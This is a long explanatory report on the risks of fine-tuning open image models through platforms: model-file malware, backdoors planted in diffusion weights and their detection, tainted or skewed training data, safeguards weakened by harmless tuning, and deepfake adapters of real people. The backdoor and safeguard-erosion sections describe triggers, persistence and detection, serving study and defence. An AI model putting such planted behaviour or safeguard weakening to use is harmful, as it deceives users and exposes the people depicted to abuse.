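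The shoe company would hardly notice if new open models stopped coming out for a year. Its adapter would keep working, and the smaller FLUX.2 klein would draw the shoe as well as before. A platform has more at stake because customers compare its models with the newest closed ones. For example, fal's revenue was flat before FLUX came out in August 2024 and rose fivefold in the month after.

Paying for a licence doesn't remove this dependence. The commercial licence that Black Forest Labs offered in 2025 did not cover new models, so a customer had to license each one separately. The company could also stop offering weights for newer models on standard terms.

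A platform can protect itself against a maker ending its open releases by offering models from several makers. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reports that the number of organizations releasing open-weight models has grown faster than the number releasing closed ones since 2023, so the open-weight makers are unlikely to all stop at once. However, these counts cover AI models of every kind, and far fewer makers release a leading image model.

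A large platform could also train a base model itself. The processor time for Z-Image cost $628,000, less than a tenth of one percent of fal's reported annualised revenue. Salaries, data and failed attempts would add considerably to that, but a large platform could probably still afford it. Judging by the many-specialist version of the game, it might wait anyway, because competitors could use the model for free if it were released, and if it were kept closed, the platform would have to persuade people to make adapters for a base that runs nowhere else.

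Some of the most useful free image models come from China, which adds a political risk. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that Western governments have debated restricting Chinese AI models over concerns about privacy, cybersecurity, censorship and dependence. If a government banned Alibaba's image models, platforms in that country that sell fine-tuning for them would have to move their customers to another base model, and every customer would need a new adapter.

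## Defects that come with a model someone else trained

A platform would hear about a government ban, but it may never find out that a base model contains planted behaviour or was trained on illegal images. The shoe company is even less likely to find out, because it sees only a web form.

### Why the weights don't show what is wrong

No method yet turns a model's weights into a list of its faults. A user can search an ordinary program's code for a suspicious command, but a model's weights are only numbers. FLUX 3 Image Klein has 5.6 billion of them, and a 67-megabyte adapter has about 34 million. Each number affects how the model draws many different things, so none of them simply stands for a rival's logo or a missing safeguard. Documentation could partly make up for this, but fewer makers now disclose their training data.

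The practical alternative is to generate pictures and look at them. If a fault appears in a share q of all pictures, the chance of missing it in n test pictures is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1% of a model's pictures, a test of 200 would miss it about 13% of the time. If all 200 are clean, the company can be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than 1.5% of pictures made with similar prompts.

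Testing a model on some prompts doesn't show how it will respond to others, and some faults appear only when the prompt contains a particular word. At 0.9 cents a picture, trying 50,000 words one at a time would cost $450, and trying every pair of them would cost more than $11 million.

### Model files that run code when opened

Opening a model file can harm a computer even before the model generates an image. Many model files use pickle, Python's own format for saving data, which stores a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Most of these instructions create numbers and lists, but some can call functions on the computer that opens the file, and an attacker can use them to run harmful code.

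*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The second figure covers only new repositories, so the risk is probably higher for someone who downloads an old model.

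Hugging Face scans uploaded files and labels them. Of the 8,859 labelled pickle files in the newer sample, 5,840 were "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues count all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless. Users have little reason to take either warning seriously when about a third of files carry one and even the more serious label can be a false alarm.

Scanners also miss real threats. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested Hugging Face's built-in scanners on files prepared for the study. The scanners gave conflicting results, and the general-purpose virus scanner reported no problem with any file. Hugging Face displays the most severe verdict, which helps only if at least one scanner detects the danger. Qin and colleagues' scanner traces a file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then assesses what they would do. It caught all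 92 malicious files in their collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. But the researchers chose those 92 from attacks they already knew about.

PyTorch, the software that most developers use to build and run models, now refuses by default to call functions outside a short approved list. This also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues sampled 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% of them contained a file that needed functions outside that list. Some software libraries therefore turn the protection off.

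The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only the weights and a table of contents, with no code to run. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that outside auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, though it adds that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. In April 2026 Hugging Face transferred the format to the PyTorch Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026).

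Safetensors protects only the weights file, but a repository can contain other files. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that the security company found on May 7, 2026. The repository included a script and instructions to run it. On Windows computers, the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

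The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers that figure almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names matching one of two auto-generated patterns. Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe. Another account had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script two weeks earlier.

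The shoe company mostly avoids this risk by training through a web form, because the platform opens the files on its own machines. The platform still has to deal with the risk, since containers like those Cog builds hold code as well as weights.

### Behaviour planted in the weights

A file that is safe to load can still hold weights that somebody has tampered with. A model with a planted behaviour, also called a backdoor, draws normally unless the prompt contains a certain trigger, which makes it draw what the attacker chose. For example, a request for a stop sign might produce a speed-limit sign.

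Fine-tuning does not reliably remove such behaviour. *Trigger without Trace* (2025) compared five kinds in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Before further training, they worked between 65.5% and 99.5% of the time. After 500 steps of training on ordinary captioned photographs, the least persistent still worked 12% of the time and the most persistent 94%. That experiment retrained the text encoder, but image-tuning services often leave it frozen, so anything planted there would remain after the shoe company's job.

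Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, also tested newer models. The behaviour they planted in Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 appeared on cue in 95% to 99% of the pictures that people checked. Later fine-tuning weakened it gradually, and adapters weakened it less than retraining the whole model did. The LoRA formula would suggest this result, because W₀ stays unchanged and there is no particular reason to expect a correction that teaches the model a shoe to cancel an unrelated behaviour.

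Some unwanted behaviour needs no trigger. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a large set of otherwise ordinary pictures, about 0.5% of which showed one brand of cola but had captions saying only "cola". After four passes through the data, 3.4% of the model's cola pictures contained a clearly recognisable logo, and after ten passes 54.8% did. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) also got models to add logos that no prompt had mentioned, without a visible loss of picture quality.

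The same thing can happen by accident, because training associates whatever the captions don't mention with the words they do contain. If a sponsor's banner hangs behind the runner in several of the fifteen photographs and no caption mentions it, the banner may appear in the catalogue.

Detecting a planted behaviour is much easier with access to the model's internals. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, recorded how a model's internal state changes from one noise-removal step to the next on harmless prompts, and trained a small network to predict the next state. If r is a summary of the state in d numbers and r̂ is the prediction, the error at step t is

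E_t = ‖r_{t+1} − r̂_{t+1}‖² / d

The method averages this error over short stretches of the process and flags the prompt if the largest average is unusually high.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, one detection method correctly sorted 96.8% to 99% of prompts into those with and without a trigger. Its accuracy varied across five kinds of planted behaviour, one of which came in an adapter. A method that looks only at finished pictures got 52.7% to 71.5%, when guessing would have got 50%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the first method got 91.2% and the picture-only method got 42.2%. A platform can run the first method on its own machines, but a customer who only receives pictures can't.

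These tests used equal numbers of prompts with and without triggers, which makes the results look better than they would in daily use. Suppose a platform's check wrongly flags 2% of ordinary prompts, and one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger. The check would raise about 200 false alarms for every prompt that contains a trigger. New kinds of planted behaviour can also evade older checks. When Wang and colleagues tested existing detectors on the kind they had developed, the F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 8% to 66%.

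In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the results show that it is possible and persistent, but not how often it occurs in public model libraries. For a shoe catalogue, a stray logo is probably a more realistic worry than planted behaviour.

### Illegal, skewed and memorised training pictures

The best-documented case of illegal training material concerns LAION-5B, the list of billions of web images used to train Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the dataset included known images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. The suspected instances make up fewer than one in a million of the dataset's entries.

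LAION took the dataset offline. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* reported that LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024 with thousands of links removed. Removing links does not change models already trained on the pictures. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, commended LAION's work and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

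Cleaning the data also may not be enough for future models. Fortune (2023) noted that, before the discovery, researchers had thought image models could produce abuse imagery only by combining what they had learned from other kinds of pictures. A model trained without illegal material may still be able to do that, so makers need safeguards as well as clean data.

Stanford's researchers could do this work because LAION had published its list. They also had help from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other specialist organisations. A downstream user can't repeat the work for a model whose training data is secret.

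Skewed training data is easier to see in the results. *BAFIS* (2026) had several models draw people in various occupations and used software to classify the faces. Every model favoured white faces with both English and German prompts, and only DALL-E 3 drew fewer than half of its faces as white in both languages. FLUX.1-dev favoured white faces but drew men and women in almost equal numbers. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew about 30% more white faces for German prompts than for English ones.

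If the shoe company asks for "a runner" two hundred times, its catalogue may therefore show much less variety than its customers do. The company can specify each runner's appearance in the prompt and count the results. A handful of pictures is too few for a reliable count. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) submitted each prompt a hundred times to each of three models, including FLUX.1 Schnell. Even a hundred pictures leave a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points. Software that sorts faces into a few groups also makes mistakes, so a person should check the pictures as well.

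A base model can also reproduce pictures from its original training data. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) used 500 known cases, some exact copies and others copies of a picture's general layout. It studied exact copies only in Stable Diffusion 1.4, because they are much rarer in newer models whose makers removed duplicates from the training data. The newer model in that comparison was Stable Diffusion 2.0, which is several years old. The maker of a current model can search its training data for duplicates, but a customer can only run a reverse image search on the pictures it plans to publish. That search will miss a copy of a photograph that was never online or is no longer there.

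### Safeguards that weaken during harmless tuning

Developers often train a model further to suppress nudity, violence or other unwanted content. A customer's fine-tuning can partly undo this, even when all the customer's training images are harmless.

In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) tuned safeguarded versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures of Pokémon and measured the share of generated images that an automatic classifier flagged as unsafe. That share often rose after tuning, but not always, depending on how the researchers had added the safeguard and how they tuned the model afterwards. It rose from 3.9% to 20.0% in one combination and from 9.2% to 13.6% in a second, but hardly changed in a third, going from 9.2% to 8.9%.

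In a milder example, FLUX.1 drew artists' signatures in only 3% of pictures before tuning, even when the prompt asked for them. After 2,000 steps on the Pokémon pictures, which contained no signatures, it drew them in 25%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model had kept the ability to draw signatures and that tuning made the model use it again. Black Forest Labs has not published how it trained FLUX.1, so it's unclear whether the company had suppressed signatures on purpose.

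Research on removing single concepts supports this. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that erased objects returned after less fine-tuning than erased styles. It suggests that a model stores an object in fewer of its weights, so fewer have to change back.

Removing a concept more thoroughly can make a model worse at drawing related things. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) examined models from which researchers had erased horses. With some methods, the horse came back when the prompt mentioned only related things such as a jockey or a saddle. Other methods prevented this but made pictures of donkeys and zebras worse. This is probably because a model links the look of a horse to many words besides "horse".

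A single clean picture proves little in either case. According to *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), a prompt that seems safe in a first test may reproduce the erased concept from different starting noise. Testing more pictures helps, especially with models that fail often. With 20 test pictures, a model that produces unsafe images 3.9% of the time would still pass 45% of tests, while one that produces them 20% of the time would pass only 1%.

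Kim and colleagues propose keeping the safeguard in a separate adapter. The platform removes it while the customer's adapter trains and adds it back for inference, so the training can't weaken it. This worked better in their tests than ordinary tuning, but it needs a platform that controls both training and inference. If the shoe company downloads its adapter and runs it elsewhere, the company depends on the new platform to add the safeguard.

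A filter on finished pictures, like the safety checker that Replicate offers, is separate from the model, so tuning doesn't change it. It can still miss unsafe pictures or reject harmless ones. The shoe company could manage without it, because an employee checks every picture before publication and catalogue prompts presumably produce very few unsafe ones. A selfie app needs the filter much more, because its users see the portraits before anyone has checked them.

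### When the base model disappears

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in late August 2024, the same week that LAION's cleaned dataset was in the news. Runway had created the model with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). ABC News identified the removed model as the older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion that Stanford's researchers had called the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining.

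Whatever the reason, software that fetched the model from its old address stopped working. The Hugging Face forum user aki0327 wanted the model for DreamBooth training but got an error page and could not read or accept the licence. Another user recommended a copy that other people had uploaded. That copy dates from early September 2024, and by November 2025 its Hugging Face page showed 2.36 million downloads.

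The withdrawal therefore did little to stop people from getting the model. It mainly caused trouble for people whose software relied on the official address, and sent them to a copy from someone they had no reason to trust. They could check that copy if they had recorded the original's checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file gives a different code, so a match means the copy is identical.

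A company that has its own copies of the base model and its adapter can keep using them if the licence allows it, unlike customers of Black Forest Labs' closed tuning service. But if a maker withdraws a model because it was trained on illegal material, the same is true of every copy, and a cautious company would train a new adapter on another base.

### The customer's own pictures

The shoe company also risks exposing its own pictures. An adapter learns from only a few pictures, and someone who has the file may be able to reconstruct some of them. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024) did this in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, using the difference between a tuned model and its base. They recovered about 20% of the training pictures in most cases, and some of the models they tested had been posted online.

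For the shoe company, 20% would be three of its fifteen photographs. The runner appears in six of the fifteen, so if the three recovered photographs were random, there would be an 82% chance that at least one shows her. The company can reduce this risk by cropping her out before training and by keeping the adapter private. A lower rank may also help, since earlier research cited by Yu and colleagues found that copying increases with an adapter's rank.

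A badly protected server exposes far more data, and obtaining it takes far less effort. TechRadar's *Top Android AI photo and video editor* reported that Cybernews researchers had found an open database belonging to the app Video AI Art Generator & Maker. It exposed 8.27 million media files, including about 2 million private photos and videos that users had uploaded. The developers secured it after Cybernews told them. Fowler (2025), in *Popular AI Generator Exposed Over One Million Images*, describes another image service whose database of 1,099,985 records had no password or encryption.

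Both cases involve consumer apps, and neither shows how well the larger tuning platforms protect uploads. A customer can't inspect a platform's storage, but can keep unreleased designs out of the training set until shortly before the launch, delete the zip file after training, and check how long the platform says it keeps its own copy.

### Checks a small customer can afford

Most of the useful checks cost little compared with a product launch. The prices below are based on 2.5 cents per picture and ten seconds for an employee paid $20 an hour to look at it.

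| Check | Rough cost | Problem it may reveal or prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Download models only from the maker's own page, in safetensors format, and run no unknown scripts | A few minutes | Harmful code |
| Look through the training photographs for logos, faces and repeated backgrounds | A few minutes | Accidental branding and exposure of the runner |
| Generate 20 pictures with the adapter and 20 without, using the same prompts and starting noise | $3 | Unwanted changes caused by tuning |
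| Generate 200 pictures from typical prompts | $16 | Faults that affect more than about 1.5% of such pictures |
| Save the photographs, captions, licence and the base model's checksum | A little storage | Withdrawal or replacement of the base |

The shoe company can skip the 200-picture test if it inspects the whole catalogue anyway. A company whose users write their own prompts should run the test and repeat it whenever the platform changes the base model.

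None of these checks is likely to find a planted trigger. To find one, the platform has to monitor the model's internal steps. The platform is also the one that can scan incoming files, keep safeguards separate during training and test them again afterwards. A customer can ask whether it takes these steps. Checks for illegal or duplicated pictures have to start with the training data, which usually only the model maker has. FLUX has no public list of sources, so outsiders can't repeat Stanford's investigation on it.

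## Custom models that depict real people

Six of the shoe company's fifteen photographs show a runner's face, and the model learns her face in the same way as it learns the shoe. The denoising loss doesn't distinguish people from objects, so an adapter that can put a shoe in two hundred settings can do the same with a person. The base model can already draw bodies, skin and light, so the adapter only has to add what makes that person recognisable.

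Deepfakes, realistic fake pictures of identifiable people, existed before these models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier methods as slow, hard to learn or unconvincing, and contrasts two models released in 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers and filtered the training data, prompts and finished pictures. Kamachee and colleagues know of no case of people using it at scale to make sexual pictures of particular individuals. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion with a filter that anyone could switch off. Early misuse mostly targeted celebrities, then spread to private people once DreamBooth could teach the model a face from a few ordinary photographs.

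Deleting a fake photograph from a website removes that copy, but an adapter can produce any number of new pictures, including scenes its maker never thought of. The maker can also share the adapter with people who have never seen the training photographs. Sites can block known abusive images by comparing uploads with a list, but the list won't include newly generated pictures.

### Counting the models

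*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted publicly downloadable models of real people. On Civitai, uploaders can tag a model "Celebrity", and almost all models with this tag were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of a real person. The study used the site's API to collect data on every model with the tag up to December 2024. It found 34,439 models with a total of 14,908,183 downloads since November 2022, or about 433 per model. Of these models, 80% were tagged as LoRA adapters.

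Some of the people depicted were not well known. The tags on 1,165 models mentioned Instagram, and one of the people had fewer than 10,000 followers there. The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts. About half the accounts had uploaded only one of the models, and one account had uploaded 975.

The study's best-known figure, that 96% of the models target women, comes from a different and smaller sample. Hawkins and colleagues searched both Civitai and Hugging Face for image models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name, dropped those with few downloads, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. They judged that 2,083 of these depicted a real person, who appeared to be a woman in 2,008 cases.

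| Base model and library | Models examined | Depicting a real person | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 7,119 | 799 | 11% |
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 | 0.3% |
| Flux, Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 | 35% |
| Flux, Hugging Face | 1,286 | 186 | 14% |

The share is probably similar for all 34,439 models. Most of them had no gender tag, but among the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups.

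Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1. By December, 44.3% of the Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people. (Hawkins was working at Google DeepMind during the research, and Google sells closed image models that compete with FLUX.)

The study relies on metadata. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no pictures, so they could not tell how good a likeness any model produced or whether it could draw nudity, and they had to infer sexual purposes from labels. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had "nude" and 46 had "nsfw" (not safe for work). An uploader may choose "sexy" because of a red-carpet dress, and one with worse intentions has good reason to omit the tag. Here too, download counts are a poor guide to the number of pictures made. The study's count of models also leaves out private ones and any that uploaders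 did not tag.

### What people ask for

Civitai also let users post bounties, which offered payment for things they wanted others to make. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. Nearly half were for sexual content. Most of the bounties (2,984) were for adapters, and 1,475 were for finished images.

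Of the requests, 323 asked for a real person, 289 of them for a woman and 31 for a man. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual. That may be an undercount, because the language model that sorted the requests rejected explicit pictures, so Ghosh and colleagues gave it only the titles and descriptions in those cases. A request that looks harmless can also lead to an adapter that somebody later uses to make sexual pictures.

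Civitai banned bounties for depictions of real people in August 2024, but such bounties continued to appear. The site's warning notice for these requests was missing from 14% of the non-sexual ones and 42% of the sexual ones.

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, July 2026), a study by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, looks at Hugging Face instead. It reports three tests of Spaces, small web apps that let visitors run a model in the browser, usually for free.

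In the first, the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task on June 25, 2026. They used a language model to review the source code of the Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of these had any check on the finished output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. The test covers only code written by the Space's author, so it would miss a safeguard inside the model itself.

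The second test partly filled that gap. The researchers gave nine models that power the most prominent image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to make the person topless. Seven of the nine did so, and although nine models are too few to reliably estimate the share across the site, these were the ones a visitor would find first. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

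For the third test, the researchers put up their own image-editing Spaces, which logged what people submitted and returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A language model classed 73% as sexual, and the researchers checked a sample of its decisions by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor.

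Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound, because they had not advertised the Spaces as sexual. The figure could also be too high, because someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and each new wording counts as a separate submission. The researchers could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Recognisable public figures accounted for only 3.6% of requests.

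These tools need only one photograph and no training, so the study is not about custom models. But it shows that people can use reference images instead of fine-tuning to create abusive images, as they can for catalogues. Because no training takes place, a check on training jobs would not catch any of these requests.

### How payment companies changed Civitai's rules

When Hawkins and colleagues collected their data, Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its pages but allowed models that could make them. An uploader could stay within the wording of the rules by showing only clothed examples. Hugging Face had a stricter written policy, which prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown. But the researchers found 197 models of real people there, and none of the descriptions they examined mentioned consent.

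Civitai seems to have been more active against child abuse material. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for such images and removing five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed for photorealistic pictures of minors, though people who make such models are likely to share them privately.

The larger change came in 2025, under pressure from card payment processors. Civitai first stopped paying creators for content showing real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. Civitai still lost its card processor and had to pause card payments on May 23, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

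The day before, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. The ban, set out in *Policy Update* (2025), applies whatever the content rating and includes even fan art of a film character if the actor is recognisable. Civitai said it had to make the change to continue talks with new payment partners, and also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. The payment companies' demand explains the breadth of the ban better, because the American law Civitai cited is about intimate images, while the ban also covers models that draw fully dressed actors.

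Tensor.Art, a similar site, soon restricted sexual content and celebrity models too. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that the site gave the same reason and called the restriction temporary.

### Where the banned models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short time before the models disappeared, and users made copies during it. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about one-seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues counted, although Civitai probably held more by May 2025.

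Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting that some of these models stayed on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* quotes the company's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, who said its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines and asked people to report any they found. She did not answer when Transformer asked whether the company was searching for such models itself.

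A year later, after AI Forensics published its study, Senator Maggie Hassan sent Hugging Face a letter asking what review an image-editing Space went through before it became public (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026). AI Forensics had sent Hugging Face the findings before publication and included some of the company's feedback in the study.

Other copies went to an archive for removed models. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied the sexual models that users of the forum 4chan shared, of which 864 (59.6%) were adapters that each depicted a particular person. The archive held 98.7% of all the models in the study. Almost all of those were first posted on Hugging Face or Civitai, and 63% had been deleted there at least once. The paper concludes that libraries should focus on stopping such models before publication, because removing them afterwards achieves little.

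That conclusion fits the people in the sample, who were already in a forum for this purpose and knew where to look. Someone who used to browse Civitai out of curiosity may never have found the archive. Measuring the effect of the ban would require counts of the pictures people made before and after it, which none of these studies provide.

### Checking for consent

Civitai said in its announcement that it was working with others in the industry on standards for verifying consent, which might allow it to host models of real people again.

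A paid tuning platform could ask for consent before it starts a job, but Replicate's instructions don't include this step. Its optional filter for nudity and violence could stop some sexual deepfakes, but it would not block a picture of the runner endorsing a rival's shoe.

Filters that look for names in prompts are even less effective with custom models. Civitai once blocked prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, but 404 Media found that Civitai's image generator still produced sexual pictures of other celebrities. With an adapter, the prompt may identify the person only by a trigger word such as TOK, which isn't on any list of names.

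The simplest check is a box in which the customer declares that everyone in the pictures has agreed, but this proves very little. In four of the bounties that Ghosh and colleagues examined, the posters claimed to want pictures of themselves or a spouse. In one case, the claim that the subject was the poster's wife appeared only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request. Nobody on the site could verify these claims, and the people depicted had no way to confirm or deny them.

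A stronger check would require the person in the photographs to take a live selfie, which face-recognition software would compare with the training pictures. This would suit a selfie app, where the customer is usually the subject. The shoe company would have to ask its runner for a selfie, which is easy if she is under contract. The check is meant to block somebody who found her pictures online and has no way to get a live selfie from her.

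### What the law forbids

In the United States, the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or computer-generated. President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025 (Rosenfeld and Myers, 2025, *2025 Take It Down Act*), and the criminal ban took effect immediately. Since May 19, 2026, covered sites have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, according to *Reminder*, a notice from the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association.

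The act covers publication, so it does not apply to somebody who makes a sexual picture of a colleague and shows it to nobody. An adapter is a file of numbers and probably does not count as an intimate image. Federal law on child abuse material has a similar gap. It has long covered computer-generated images that look like photographs of a real child, but Congress wrote it with pictures in mind, so it applies more clearly to a model's output than to the model itself.

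The law in England and Wales goes further on private use. Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent has been a crime since January 31, 2024, under offences that the Online Safety Act introduced. Making one was still legal when Hawkins and colleagues wrote, though the government had announced that it would change this. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create such an image of an adult or ask someone else to create it, and the offence took effect on February 6, 2026. Making or possessing realistic computer-generated images of child abuse was already illegal. The government's Crime and Policing Bill of February 2025 proposed a separate offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a model designed to produce such images, with up to five years in prison.

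European Union Directive 2024/1385, adopted in May 2024, requires member states to criminalise producing sexual deepfakes and then making them available to the public. Member states have until June 14, 2027 to comply, so the date this becomes a crime depends on the country. Like the American act, the directive does not cover images that are never shared.

The second measure, an addition to the EU's AI Act, concerns the tools themselves. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it as a ban on AI systems that are designed to create non-consensual intimate content or child abuse material, or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The European Parliament approved the ban on June 16, 2026, to start on December 2, 2026. When Bouchaud and Semenzin wrote in July, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still had to adopt it formally.

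Stan argues that the ban will miss its target because the tools on Hugging Face don't need to be apps. That may be too pessimistic. A Space that undresses people on request and has no moderation seems to fit the part about missing safeguards, whatever its author calls it. An adapter in a library is a harder case, because it does nothing until someone combines it with a base model. (The next section deals with how the AI Act divides duties between the companies involved.)

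### Is training on a platform safer than training at home?

A platform has the photographs before training starts, has the customer's payment details, and can check the finished pictures. A home computer offers none of this, so it seems better for people to train on platforms.

These opportunities only help if the platform uses them. Kamachee and colleagues note that in late December 2025 people used the image-editing feature of Grok, xAI's closed model, to make as many as 7,751 sexualised images an hour. xAI ran the model on its own service, so it could have refused every request.

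Even a careful platform may find nothing wrong with the training pictures for an abusive adapter, because they can be ordinary holiday photographs that would pass a nudity filter. Checking the generated images is more useful, but a platform cannot check images made elsewhere with a downloaded adapter, and both Replicate and fal allow downloads. To keep control, a platform would have to block downloads of adapters trained on faces and prevent customers from switching off the output checker. Customers with harmless portraits would then be unable to move their adapters to another platform.

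Kamachee and colleagues argue that platform restrictions reduce harm even though determined people can get round them by training a model at home on a consumer graphics card, partly because many of those who make such pictures are teenagers. They compare this with film and music piracy, where one study found that removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is imperfect because people who pirate a film could buy it legally instead, while there is no legal version of sexual pictures of a classmate.

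The bounties are more direct evidence. People offered money for thousands of adapters, so many of them either could not train one themselves or didn't want to. In *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman found 593 listings for sexual AI content on Fiverr, a site for hiring freelancers, and 20.7% of the listings offered to train a custom model. Obstacles therefore matter to a good share of customers, but they are cheap to overcome, since the average bounty paid only about $5 to $6.

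How much abuse a platform can prevent by screening training jobs depends on who the target is. One person with a graphics card can train an adapter for a film star and share it with everybody, so screening achieves little unless libraries also refuse the file. No ready-made adapter is likely to exist for a private person such as the runner. Anyone who wanted one would have to train it or pay someone to, and a platform that refused the job could prevent some abuse. But private people are also the hardest to protect automatically. Software can recognise a film star and stop the job, but the runner's face matches nothing in a list of celebrities, so the platform would need proof of her consent.

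Makers of base models can also influence training on home computers through what they leave out of the training data. Stability AI filtered sexual pictures out of the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 sexual models on Civitai based on the 1.x versions and only 186 based on the 2.x versions, a 199-fold difference. Much of that gap exists because people had mostly stopped building on the 2.x versions, which also had about 80 times fewer models for ordinary purposes, based on the ratios in the paper. Some users said they had abandoned 2.0 because of the filtering. The ratio of sexual to other models was still lower for the 2.x versions, at 0.20 compared with 0.49 for the 1.x versions. That is a worthwhile reduction, and it applies on a home computer as much as on a platform.

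Screening also intrudes on the privacy of innocent customers, because a platform that checks faces must process everyone's. Suppose it gets 10,000 training jobs with faces in a month and 1% of them are abusive. If its software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it stops 90 abusive jobs and flags 495 harmless ones. Employees would then look through the private photographs of 585 customers, more than five in six of whom had done nothing wrong. These rates are invented, but false alarms are likely to be a problem here for the same reason as in checks for planted behaviour.

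Consent checks require a platform to handle selfies and perhaps identity documents, which could be exposed if it stores them. Image apps have already left millions of files in open databases. A platform can limit the risk by comparing the selfie with the training pictures once, then deleting it and keeping only the result. If it does, asking for a selfie seems justified for any job that trains on a person. It would be excessive for a job where a face is only in the background, and the shoe company can avoid the check by cropping the runner out.

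## Who is legally responsible for an adapted model

Suppose the shoe company wants a cartoon hero to wear its new shoe in a few advertisements but has no licence for the character. An employee uses a platform to train an adapter for FLUX 3 Image Klein on twenty stills from the animated series, then publishes the pictures it generates. The studio that owns the hero could seek compensation from the company, the platform, the library that hosted the base model, or the model maker.

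Copyright law distinguishes direct infringement (copying or publishing a protected work oneself) from secondary or contributory infringement (helping others to do so or dealing in illegal copies). The EU's AI Act adds duties to document models and label pictures, which apply even if nobody has copied anything.

### The company that chose the pictures

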